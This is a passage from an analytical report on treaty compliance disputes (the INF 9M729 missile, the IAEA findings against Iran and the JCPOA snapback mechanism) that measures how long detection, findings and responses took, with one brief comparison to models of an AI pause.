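The United States did not call a meeting of the commission for more than two years after its finding. Gottemoeller said in 2015 that she would be "delighted" to convene one if there were "some inkling" that it would help, but Russia would not even acknowledge the missile. The commission met in November 2016, at American request, and made no progress. At its second meeting, in Geneva in December 2017, the participants agreed that the treaty was important, but Russia continued to deny that it had tested the missile to a banned range.

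Most of the diplomacy took place outside the commission. Huntsman (2019), then US ambassador to Moscow, wrote in *A Forced Decision* that American officials had raised the missile more than 30 times since 2013 and that technical experts had met six times. Two months earlier, in the State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018), he had counted about five expert meetings, including both sessions of the commission. The sixth was presumably a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019. Gottemoeller says she raised the missile more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016.

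What the experts could do at the meetings matters more than how many meetings there were. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show a 9M729 to American specialists through the commission, so that they could, for example, look at the size of its fuel tanks to help estimate its range. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary who had taken over Gottemoeller's arms control work, said that participants had discussed such ideas in the commission without making progress. An exhibition needed Russia's consent, and until December 2017 Russia maintained that it had nothing to exhibit.

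### The response came after deployment

American officials had no response ready in July 2014. That year the Joint Staff assessed the military threat and the Pentagon reviewed options. At the December 2015 hearing Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, described new spending on European defence, including tanks and artillery stored in eastern Europe for American forces, and better defences against cruise missiles. The spending responded to Russian behaviour in general, above all in Ukraine. He said the investments would go ahead "irrespective of Russia's decision to return to compliance", so they gave Moscow no particular reason to give up the missile. Rogers feared that the response to the INF violation would "blend into" everything else.

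The Trump administration then spent most of 2017 on a review. On 8 December, 40 months after the finding, it announced the first measures aimed specifically at the 9M729. The Pentagon would start research on an American missile of the same class, within the treaty's limits, and the government would take economic measures tied to organisations that had helped develop and build the Russian one. The administration promised to stop both if Russia complied.

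By then the missile had been deployed for a year. In October 2016 the press reported that Russia was producing more missiles than a test programme needed. Russia deployed them that December, keeping one unit at the test site and moving another to a base elsewhere in the country. By late 2018 it had several battalions. In 2015, twelve months before the deployment, Gottemoeller had told Congress that exposure had already done Russia considerable harm, because Moscow was no longer free to pursue the missile "unconstrained".

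Measured from the first test to the first deployed missile, Russia's breakout time was more than eight years. Detection took about three of those years, which left roughly five to respond. The Americans missed that window by a year, even though Russia had moved very slowly.

The military stakes were lower than this suggests. General James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Gottemoeller was puzzled that Russia wanted the missile, because its legal weapons could already reach the same targets. Coats, however, thought Russia wanted cheap, survivable missiles with which to coerce NATO's European members, while the treaty kept the United States from building its own. Both views can be true, but a government that sees little immediate danger has less reason to hurry. The Obama administration also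 believed that keeping the treaty was worth some patience.

### Allies and the two deadlines

The treaty protected Europe more than it protected the United States, so Washington wanted its European allies to agree before it did anything drastic. They did so more than four years after the American finding. In September 2014 the allies only called on Russia to preserve the treaty. In July 2016 they asked it to answer the American charges. Two years later they said that, without a credible answer, the "most plausible assessment" was a violation. Roberts observed of earlier disputes that allies often hesitate to accept American evidence. In this dispute, the public could see very little of that evidence.

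On 20 October 2018, without waiting for the last step, Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The allies then delayed the withdrawal. Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) describes how Germany led the effort to give diplomacy one more chance, and the White House later credited the extra time to consultations with Chancellor Angela Merkel and others. In return, Washington got the allied support it had lacked. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a material breach, and NATO's foreign ministers backed him the same day.

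More than five years after the first complaint, Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply. Huntsman said this was the first time the United States had "actually started a clock". The deadline was shorter than the three months in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, which the United States has never ratified.

When they ran out, on 2 February 2019, Washington suspended its obligations because of the material breach, so it no longer had to observe the ban. It separately gave notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required six months' warning and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. Putin suspended Russia's participation as well. Huntsman said the United States could still revoke its notice if Russia complied, but neither happened, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

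The formal exit took eight months from the declaration of a material breach, which is quick for this dispute. But the six-month notice period alone could be long compared with the catch-up times in models of an AI pause.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019), neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement. The United States also hardened its terms. On 6 December 2018, Thompson said Russia could get rid of the missile or its launcher, or modify the missile so that it no longer exceeded the permitted range. By mid-January she would accept only verifiable destruction.

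### Russia's case

Russia denied throughout that it had broken the treaty. After admitting that the 9M729 existed, it described the missile as an upgrade for the Iskander-M, a legal short-range system. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown "less than 480 km". He called the American claims "fabrications".

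At the Geneva meeting on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach a banned range. In exchange, the United States would show that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, and Thompson argued that an inspection could not confirm the missile's range.

Eight days later Russia went ahead with its own display for foreign military attachés and the press. It exhibited the missile's canister and said the 9M729 was slightly longer than the older 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. It said the extra length added no range. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away, calling it a public relations event. Their objection was reasonable, because a closed canister shows nothing about fuel, and a single flight of 480 kilometres does not show how far a missile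 could go with full tanks. But by boycotting the display and turning down the Geneva offer, the Americans also passed up a chance to ask for better evidence, such as a look inside the missile. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

Russia also accused the United States of three violations:

- The United States tested its missile defences against target rockets, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia said these were intermediate-range missiles. Washington replied that they were research boosters, which the treaty allowed.
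- American armed drones, Russia argued, were ground-launched cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies by aerodynamic lift, and a drone carrying weapons fits those words fairly well, although it is built to come home.
- The American missile defence site in Romania, with another planned in Poland, used the Mk-41, a launcher that on navy ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia said that on land this made it a banned launcher.

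Russia's charge about the launcher was the most awkward for Washington. McKeon told Congress that the Romanian site lacked the fire control system and other capabilities of a ship's Tomahawk launcher. That may well be true, but Russia could not verify it by looking at the launcher from outside. NTI (2019), a nonproliferation organisation, dates the charge to 28 July 2014, about when Washington published its own finding. The timing suggests that Russia made the charge in response, though it had raised at least one of its three complaints years earlier.

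None of Russia's three charges against the United States would have made the 9M729 legal. They gave Moscow a reason to insist that both sides make concessions, but Washington refused because it was sure of the Russian violation and rejected the charges against itself.

Russia also disliked the treaty because China, India, Pakistan and Iran had missiles of the banned class or were developing them, and under it Russia could not match them. In 2007 Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country signed up. The same year the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave. It could have done so lawfully with six months' notice. Instead it stayed in and built the missile secretly, which kept the United States bound for 11 more years. Coats suspected that this was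 Russia's motive.

### The missile outlasted the treaty

The 9M729 dispute ended with the missile still in service and the United States free to build missiles of the same kind. In Iklé's terms, the remedy was restorative, and Russia did not have to give anything up. The Krasnoyarsk dispute, by contrast, ended with the Soviets demolishing the radar.

After the treaty lapsed, Russia declared its own moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, though in NATO's view it had already deployed one. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. The treaty had lapsed six years earlier, although the Kyiv Independent described the decision as Moscow leaving it.

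That October Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, the first confirmation of its use in combat. Another senior Ukrainian official counted 23 launches since August and two in 2022, while the moratorium was still in force, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). One missile reportedly flew 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the maximum range Ryabkov gave. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and Russia has had years to modify the missile since he described it, but the reported distance fits what American officials had said since 2014 without publishing their evidence.

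## The noncompliance findings against Iran, 2002 to 2006 and 2019 to 2025: inspectors, a board and the Security Council

In both disputes with Moscow, the United States gathered its own evidence and nobody could rule on it. The accusations against Iran went to the IAEA, which has its own inspectors. A majority of the 35 governments on its Board of Governors can find a state in noncompliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board has found Iran in noncompliance twice. It made the first finding in September 2005, three years after an exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made the second in June 2025, more than six years after inspectors took the first incriminating samples. Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

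### Five steps and no deadline

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under a safeguards agreement in force since 1974, it must also declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check the declarations. Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens if a state fails to do so. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, breaks the procedure into five steps:

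1. The inspectors report noncompliance to the IAEA's Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of noncompliance.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time. It does not have to make a finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one. Once it has made a finding, it must report it, but the Statute sets no time limit. Governments can therefore wait as long as they like before the finding and again before the report.

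No government has a veto on the Board, and abstentions do not count, so 19 votes against three are enough. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but a resolution there needs nine of the 15 votes, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto it. The Board can cut off the IAEA's technical help and suspend a state's privileges as a member, but these penalties are weak by comparison.

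### The disclosure of Natanz and the first finding

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was to be a plant for enriching uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in reactor fuel and bombs.

Building the plant in secret was not clearly illegal. Under the rules Iran then followed, a state normally did not have to send the IAEA a new facility's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Inspectors spent most of 2003 finding out whether Iran had also hidden material. In June, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed to declare uranium it had imported in 1991. Inspectors then asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. Iran made them wait for months and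 renovated the building in the meantime, but they still found traces of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iran imports uranium without declaring it | Violation begins (at the latest) |
| 14 August 2002 | An exile group reveals Natanz | Detection (at the latest) |
| September 2002 | ElBaradei asks Iran about Natanz | First complaint |
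| 21 October 2003 | Iran agrees in Tehran to suspend enrichment | |
| 10 November 2003 | ElBaradei reports Iran's breaches in detail | |
| 26 November 2003 | The Board deplores the breaches but makes no finding | |
| 15 November 2004 | Iran agrees to a wider suspension in the Paris deal | |
| 8 August 2005 | Iran resumes converting uranium | |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in noncompliance | Finding |
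| 4 February 2006 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | |
| 31 July 2006 | Resolution 1696 orders Iran to suspend enrichment | |
| 23 December 2006 | Resolution 1737 imposes sanctions | Response |

The first sanctions came 52 months after the disclosure, and 37 of those months passed before the finding. Better evidence would not have shortened the wait by much. ElBaradei's report of November 2003 already described a centrifuge programme that Iran had hidden for 18 years, with "resultant breaches of its obligation to comply" with the safeguards agreement. The Board made its finding 22 months later, based on the breaches described in that report.

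### What the delay of 2003 bought

The foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) flew to Tehran on 21 October 2003. Iran promised to answer the IAEA's questions, suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and more information. In return, the ministers told Iran that keeping these promises "should enable the immediate situation to be resolved by the IAEA Board". Goldschmidt explains that this meant the E3 would not seek to send the matter to the Security Council in November. Iran confirmed its promises on the day ElBaradei issued his report. The United States had wanted a finding of noncompliance, but it accepted a resolution that criticised Iran without one.

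The case for the delay is that Iran stopped enriching uranium. It began testing a small cascade of ten linked centrifuges at Natanz in August 2003, but then enriched no uranium there until February 2006. Inspectors also had wider access under the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. That judgment partly supports the Europeans, although Iran may have been responding more to the exposure of its nuclear work, or to the American invasion of Iraq that spring, than to the Board's restraint.

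Critics reply that Iran used the time to prepare. It read the first deal narrowly and kept making centrifuge parts. It promised in February 2004 to stop, but resumed that summer, when the Board criticised it again. The Paris deal of November 2004 closed these gaps by covering both the manufacture of parts and uranium conversion, the step that turns uranium ore concentrate into gas for the centrifuges. It held for less than nine months. Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's negotiators, later told an Iranian audience that the calm created by the talks had allowed Iran to finish its conversion plant at Isfahan. He had reason to exaggerate, because he was defending his record against domestic critics who thought he had conceded too much. But Iran did finish the plant, and it was the first thing Iran restarted in August 2005.

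Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department during most of the dispute, argues that the Board treated similar cases inconsistently and that Iran exploited this. The Board found Libya in noncompliance in March 2004, but made no finding against South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, although both had failed to declare nuclear work. Iran later claimed that the Board's decision to report it in 2006 had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that ElBaradei described both Iran's and Libya's conduct as a breach of the "obligation to comply", which he says means the same thing. Goldschmidt's argument is stronger, but Iran could hardly have made its claim if the Board had acted on ElBaradei's report when it came out.

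The Board's decision on Libya also suggests that it had another option with Iran in 2003. It reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation. The Council then welcomed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes, and no sanctions followed. In principle the Board could have recorded Iran's noncompliance in the same way and left the suspension in place.

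Iran might not have accepted that. Libya had agreed to dismantle its programme, whereas Iran had agreed only to pause, in return for staying out of the Security Council. In November 2003 a working suspension was probably more useful than a finding of noncompliance, since the Council might well have done nothing in response to one. The case for waiting was much weaker by the summer of 2004, when Iran was openly making centrifuge parts again and the Board still had no finding to rely on.

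Goldschmidt wanted to remove some of this discretion. He proposed that the Board treat any special report on a state as a report of noncompliance unless the Director General stated otherwise. He also wanted the Security Council to adopt a standing rule requiring any noncompliant state that did not cooperate fully to suspend enrichment. Governments would then have agreed on the first response before knowing which country it would apply to. The Council has not adopted such a rule.

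### From the finding to sanctions

After Iran restarted conversion in August 2005, the Europeans had little reason to keep waiting. On 24 September, the Board found Iran in noncompliance by 22 votes to one, with Venezuela against and 12 states abstaining, including Russia and China. To win over hesitant members, the sponsors postponed the report to the Security Council. The resolution stated only that the Board would "address the timing and content" of the report.

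In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz and announced that it would resume enrichment research. On 4 February the Board voted by 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour. Iran's decision to restart seems to have changed votes that its breaches had not. Iran responded to the referral by ending its voluntary use of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost the access it had given them just as the dispute reached the Council, which had the power to punish Iran.

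The permanent members had agreed that the Council would take no action before March. At the end of that month the Council issued a statement asking Iran to suspend enrichment within 30 days. In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent, a level suitable for power reactors, in a cascade of 164 centrifuges. In July the Council voted 14 to one for Resolution 1696, which made suspension compulsory by 31 August. Iran ignored it, and on 23 December all 15 members voted for Resolution 1737, which banned trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear and missile technology and froze the assets of people and organisations involved in its programmes.

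The sanctions came well before Iran could have had a bomb. In 2007 American intelligence agencies thought it might be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one sometime between 2010 and 2015. The response therefore met the timing condition, but Iran kept installing centrifuges after Resolution 1737 and through four more years of new sanctions resolutions. It accepted firm limits only in the interim deal of 2013 and the JCPOA of 2015.

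### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

The second dispute began with an archive of old Iranian nuclear documents, which Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse early in 2018. Israel used the archive to point to places that Iran had never declared. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at one of them, Turquzabad, and found particles of processed uranium. Iran refused them access to two other sites for months in 2020. When they got in, they found uranium there as well.

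The Board spent five years asking Iran for an explanation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the text of the second finding, lists five earlier resolutions. The table gives the votes on these and later resolutions, with the 2005 and 2006 votes for comparison.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Finds noncompliance |
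| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reports Iran to the Security Council |
| 19 June 2020 | 25 | 2 | 7 | Calls on Iran to grant access to two sites |
| 8 June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Calls on Iran to explain the traces |
| 17 November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Calls the explanation "essential and urgent" |
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Repeats the demands |
| 21 November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Asks for a comprehensive report |
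| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Finds noncompliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Asks for information on the uranium stockpile |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Regrets that Iran has not remedied its noncompliance |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reports Iran to the Security Council |

Support on the board fell during the wait, from 30 governments for the resolution of June 2022 to 19 for the noncompliance finding three years later. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against every resolution from 2020 on. MyJoyOnline reported that Burkina Faso also voted against the finding.

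Several things slowed the Board down. Western governments were trying to revive the JCPOA in 2021 and 2022, and the E3 dropped a critical resolution in March 2021 to avoid upsetting the talks. Iran also cooperated just enough to make patience look reasonable, as in a March 2023 joint statement with the IAEA that it never fully carried out. And it retaliated against the Board's resolutions, so a government on the Board could reasonably doubt whether another would do any good. Iran removed IAEA cameras in June 2022, started enriching uranium to 60 per cent at a second plant that November, and brought more advanced centrifuges into use after the vote of November 2024.

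Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, delivered the comprehensive report on 31 May 2025. According to the IAEA's resolution, he concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which had been part of a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He also concluded that Iran had stored material or contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it all elsewhere, and that the IAEA does not know where. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it had to. Grossi reported no credible indication of a similar secret programme still under way.

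Twelve days later, the Board voted that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to noncompliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board put off the report to the Security Council, as it had in 2005, in almost the same words.

The second finding came 76 months after the samples from Turquzabad, about twice as long as the first one took. The evidence was harder to interpret because inspectors had to reconstruct work that had ended about 20 years earlier, using specks of uranium from sites that Iran had cleaned up. Such old work also looked less pressing than an enrichment plant under construction.

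Meanwhile Iran's nuclear programme had advanced far more than it did during the first dispute. In 2019 Iran had no uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms, according to Grossi's IAEA report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Grossi has said this would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. That month the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so it no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

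The Board did not base its finding on this stockpile. Iran had declared the uranium and let inspectors measure it, so producing it broke the limits of the JCPOA but not the safeguards agreement. The noncompliance procedure therefore dealt with old, missing uranium for six years while Iran openly built up the more dangerous stockpile.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and kept up the attacks until 24 June. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The finding probably did not cause the Israeli attack, because Israel must have spent months preparing for it, and President Trump's deadline for talks with Iran had also just run out. But the finding may have made the attack easier to justify, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the way for it.

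Resolutions had not ended Iran's enrichment, but the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to the Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (September 2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association wrote that Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium but still had the capacity and materials to start again. Davenport also called the strikes illegal. The IAEA's member states had resolved in earlier years that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law, and Grossi reminded the Board of this on the first day of the strikes.

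The strikes also ended the inspections. The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Before the attack, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They have verified none of it since. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that much of it is probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that is too deep for American bombs to destroy. The strikes blocked the entrance. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to go in, but Iran refused.

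Grajewski (2025), in *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, argues that force can delay Iran's programme but not eliminate it, and that the strikes led Iran to restrict inspectors further. She acknowledges that Iran had already been restricting them severely since 2021. But the loss after June 2025 was much greater, because the IAEA could no longer count Iran's declared uranium, the one thing it had still been able to count. The strikes delayed enrichment, but they also led to the loss of the information needed to estimate the length of the delay. If Iran tried to build a bomb from the missing uranium, other countries might detect it later than they would have before the attack, or not at all.

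### Fifteen months to send a report

The inspectors regained some access in the months after the war. In late August 2025 they returned to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which the strikes had not hit. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. They described the agreement differently, and the Europeans objected that it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. But by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025).

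Iran first said it would suspend the Cairo agreement when UN sanctions returned that September under the separate snapback procedure. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution asking for information about the uranium stockpile and the bombed plants (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*). The same day, Iran declared the agreement over. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) attributes the formal cancellation to the vote. As in 2006, a step meant to press Iran into cooperating led to inspectors losing access.

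The Board still had to report its finding to the Security Council. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the Board by the United States and the E3, says the Board did not do so in June, September or November 2025, or in March or June 2026. It says the Board wanted to give Iran time "to choose a different path", but that this patience did not improve Iran's cooperation. The Board's resolution of June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026; Grossi's IAEA report has the same title), did little more than express regret that Iran had remedied nothing in 12 months.

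On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after the noncompliance finding. The same step took 133 days in 2005 and 2006. Only Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China then joined Iran in stating that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

The 2003 delay at least led Iran to suspend enrichment. The five postponements of 2025 and 2026 led at most to the Cairo agreement, which lasted ten weeks. But reporting Iran sooner would probably have achieved little. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described new sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Eight days after the Board's vote, the two countries vetoed a resolution to keep the panel of experts that monitors existing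 sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The Council discussed the Board's report on 27 October. Grossi urged Iran to let his inspectors in, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic.

The Council's politics have changed since 2006, while the Board's procedure has stayed the same. Russia and China let the first referral lead to sanctions within 11 months. Twenty years later, the same five steps led back to the Council, but its members could not agree to punish Iran.

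### Access in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, hitting some nuclear sites, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. Since then its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in early June and from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent and has little to do with the dispute. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a statement for the same four Western powers, Farrey (2026) complained that Iran had supplied no information about its declared facilities or material during the previous quarter.

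Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow. In November it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also worries that information it gives the inspectors will leak, and an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme must have increased that fear. The four Western powers answer that Grossi sees no technical reason to keep inspectors out and that safeguards are not negotiable.

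Iran's fear of attack is believable after two bombing campaigns in nine months. It explains Iran's reluctance to reveal the uranium's location better than it explains Iran's silence about the undamaged facilities, many of which inspectors had visited without incident in the autumn of 2025.

IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 they had not seen Iran's stock for 17 months. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the bombing began on 13 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it that day. The IAEA still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains any nuclear material.

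## The Iran deal's dispute clock and the return of UN sanctions, 2020 to 2025

The IAEA's Board could wait as long as it liked before acting on Iran's breaches, and even after it acted, Russia or China could veto sanctions in the Security Council. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal (JCPOA) tried to remove both problems by setting a day limit for each stage of a dispute and designing the last vote so that nobody could veto the return of sanctions. Under these rules, a complaint could lead to sanctions in about 65 days. France, Germany and the UK complained in January 2020, and the sanctions came back five years and eight months later.

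### Thirty-five days of talks

In return for the deal's limits on Iran, the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal (copy published by the German Federal Foreign Office) set out what a party could do if it thought another was breaking its commitments.

| Step | What happens | Limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Officials from all the parties try to settle the complaint | 15 days | 15 days |
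| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both at once | Ministers discuss the complaint; the board gives an opinion | 15 days | 30 days |
| Final review | The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 35 days |
| Security Council | The Council votes on keeping sanctions lifted | 30 days | 65 days |

The advisory board would have three members, one appointed by each side and one independent, and its opinion would not be binding. If the accuser then judged that the problem amounted to "significant non-performance", a term the deal left undefined, it could go to the Security Council without a ruling or a majority.

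The parties could extend the time limits for the Joint Commission and the ministers only by consensus, so Iran could not drag out the talks unless its accuser agreed. After 35 days the accuser could notify the Security Council or stop keeping its own commitments, but it did not have to do either.

### The reversed vote

Any permanent member of the Security Council can ordinarily veto sanctions to protect a friendly state. Davenport explained in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that the powers negotiating with Iran worried about such a veto.

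Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. After a notification of non-compliance, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it does not adopt that resolution within 30 days, six earlier sanctions resolutions come back into force at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A permanent member can therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them from returning. Deadlock in the Council usually helps the accused state, but here it restores the sanctions.

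To prevent stalling, the Council's president has to propose the resolution if no member does so within ten days. The country that notified the Council can still stop the process by telling it that the problem has been solved.

The mechanism had two limitations that mattered later. First, Iran had said on record that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so using snapback would probably end the deal, and the procedure offered no smaller penalty. Second, snapback was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

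### Breaches that Iran announced

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and began to reimpose American sanctions, although Iran was complying. A year later Iran announced that it would stop meeting some of its commitments. By November 2019 it had more enriched uranium than the deal allowed, had enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent, above the permitted 3.67, and had restarted enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant where the deal prohibited it. On 5 January 2020 it dropped the limit on centrifuges and declared that its programme "no longer faces any operational restrictions".

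Paragraph 26 of the deal gave Iran an argument for doing this. It recorded Iran's warning that it would treat new American nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The E3 answered that Iran had never taken its grievance through the dispute procedure. Both points are fair, since the United States had broken the deal first but Iran had skipped the steps the deal set out for an injured party.

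Iran announced these breaches and IAEA inspectors measured them, so detection took almost no time and nobody disputed the facts.

The E3 voiced concern publicly in November 2019 and warned Iran in December that they might use the dispute procedure. They invoked it on 14 January 2020 in their *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020). If everyone had met the procedure's deadlines, UN sanctions could have returned by 20 March.

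The limits lasted ten days, until 24 January, when Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and coordinator of the Joint Commission, announced that the parties had agreed to extend the timeline because the issues were complex. Emmott (2020), in *Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N*, reported in early February that the extension was indefinite. Borrell wanted to avoid a strict deadline that would send the dispute to the Security Council, and he thought progress depended on keeping IAEA inspectors in Iran.

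The E3 said that they were acting to preserve the deal and were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure" on Iran. The last step of the procedure they had started would probably destroy the deal, so they had good reason not to reach it.

According to *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*, a chronology by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Joint Commission met in February and September 2020 and passed the matter to experts. Foreign ministers met informally on 21 December, eleven months after the E3's complaint. Meanwhile, Iran had filed a complaint against the E3 on 3 July. Two weeks later, Borrell extended that timeline too, again citing complexity.

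### The American attempt of August 2020

The Trump administration wanted to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to end in October 2020. On 14 August the Security Council voted on an American draft resolution to do so, and only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in favour. Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the nuclear deal, and claimed to have started snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions.

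In its *Letter dated 21 August 2020* (2020), the United States argued that it could still use the deal's enforcement mechanism even though it had left the deal. Resolution 2231 let any "JCPOA participant State" give the notification, and the preceding paragraph named the United States as a participant. The drafters had added the word "State" to exclude the European Union, which was also listed, so they knew how to narrow the right. The United States also argued that the deal was a political arrangement, and that leaving it could not change the wording of a Council resolution.

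Thirteen of the Council's 15 members wrote to its president to object to the American notification, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our August Forecast* (2020). They mainly argued that a state that has withdrawn is no longer a participant. The president that month, Dian Triansyah Djani of Indonesia, said he could take no further action because the members disagreed. When the 30 days ran out, the E3 said in another *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) that the notification was "incapable of having legal effect".

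The American argument fits the words of the resolution better than most of its critics acknowledged. The main objection is that the negotiators created snapback to protect parties that were keeping the deal, and the United States wanted to use it after abandoning its own commitments. No court ever decided whether the United States had the right to do so.

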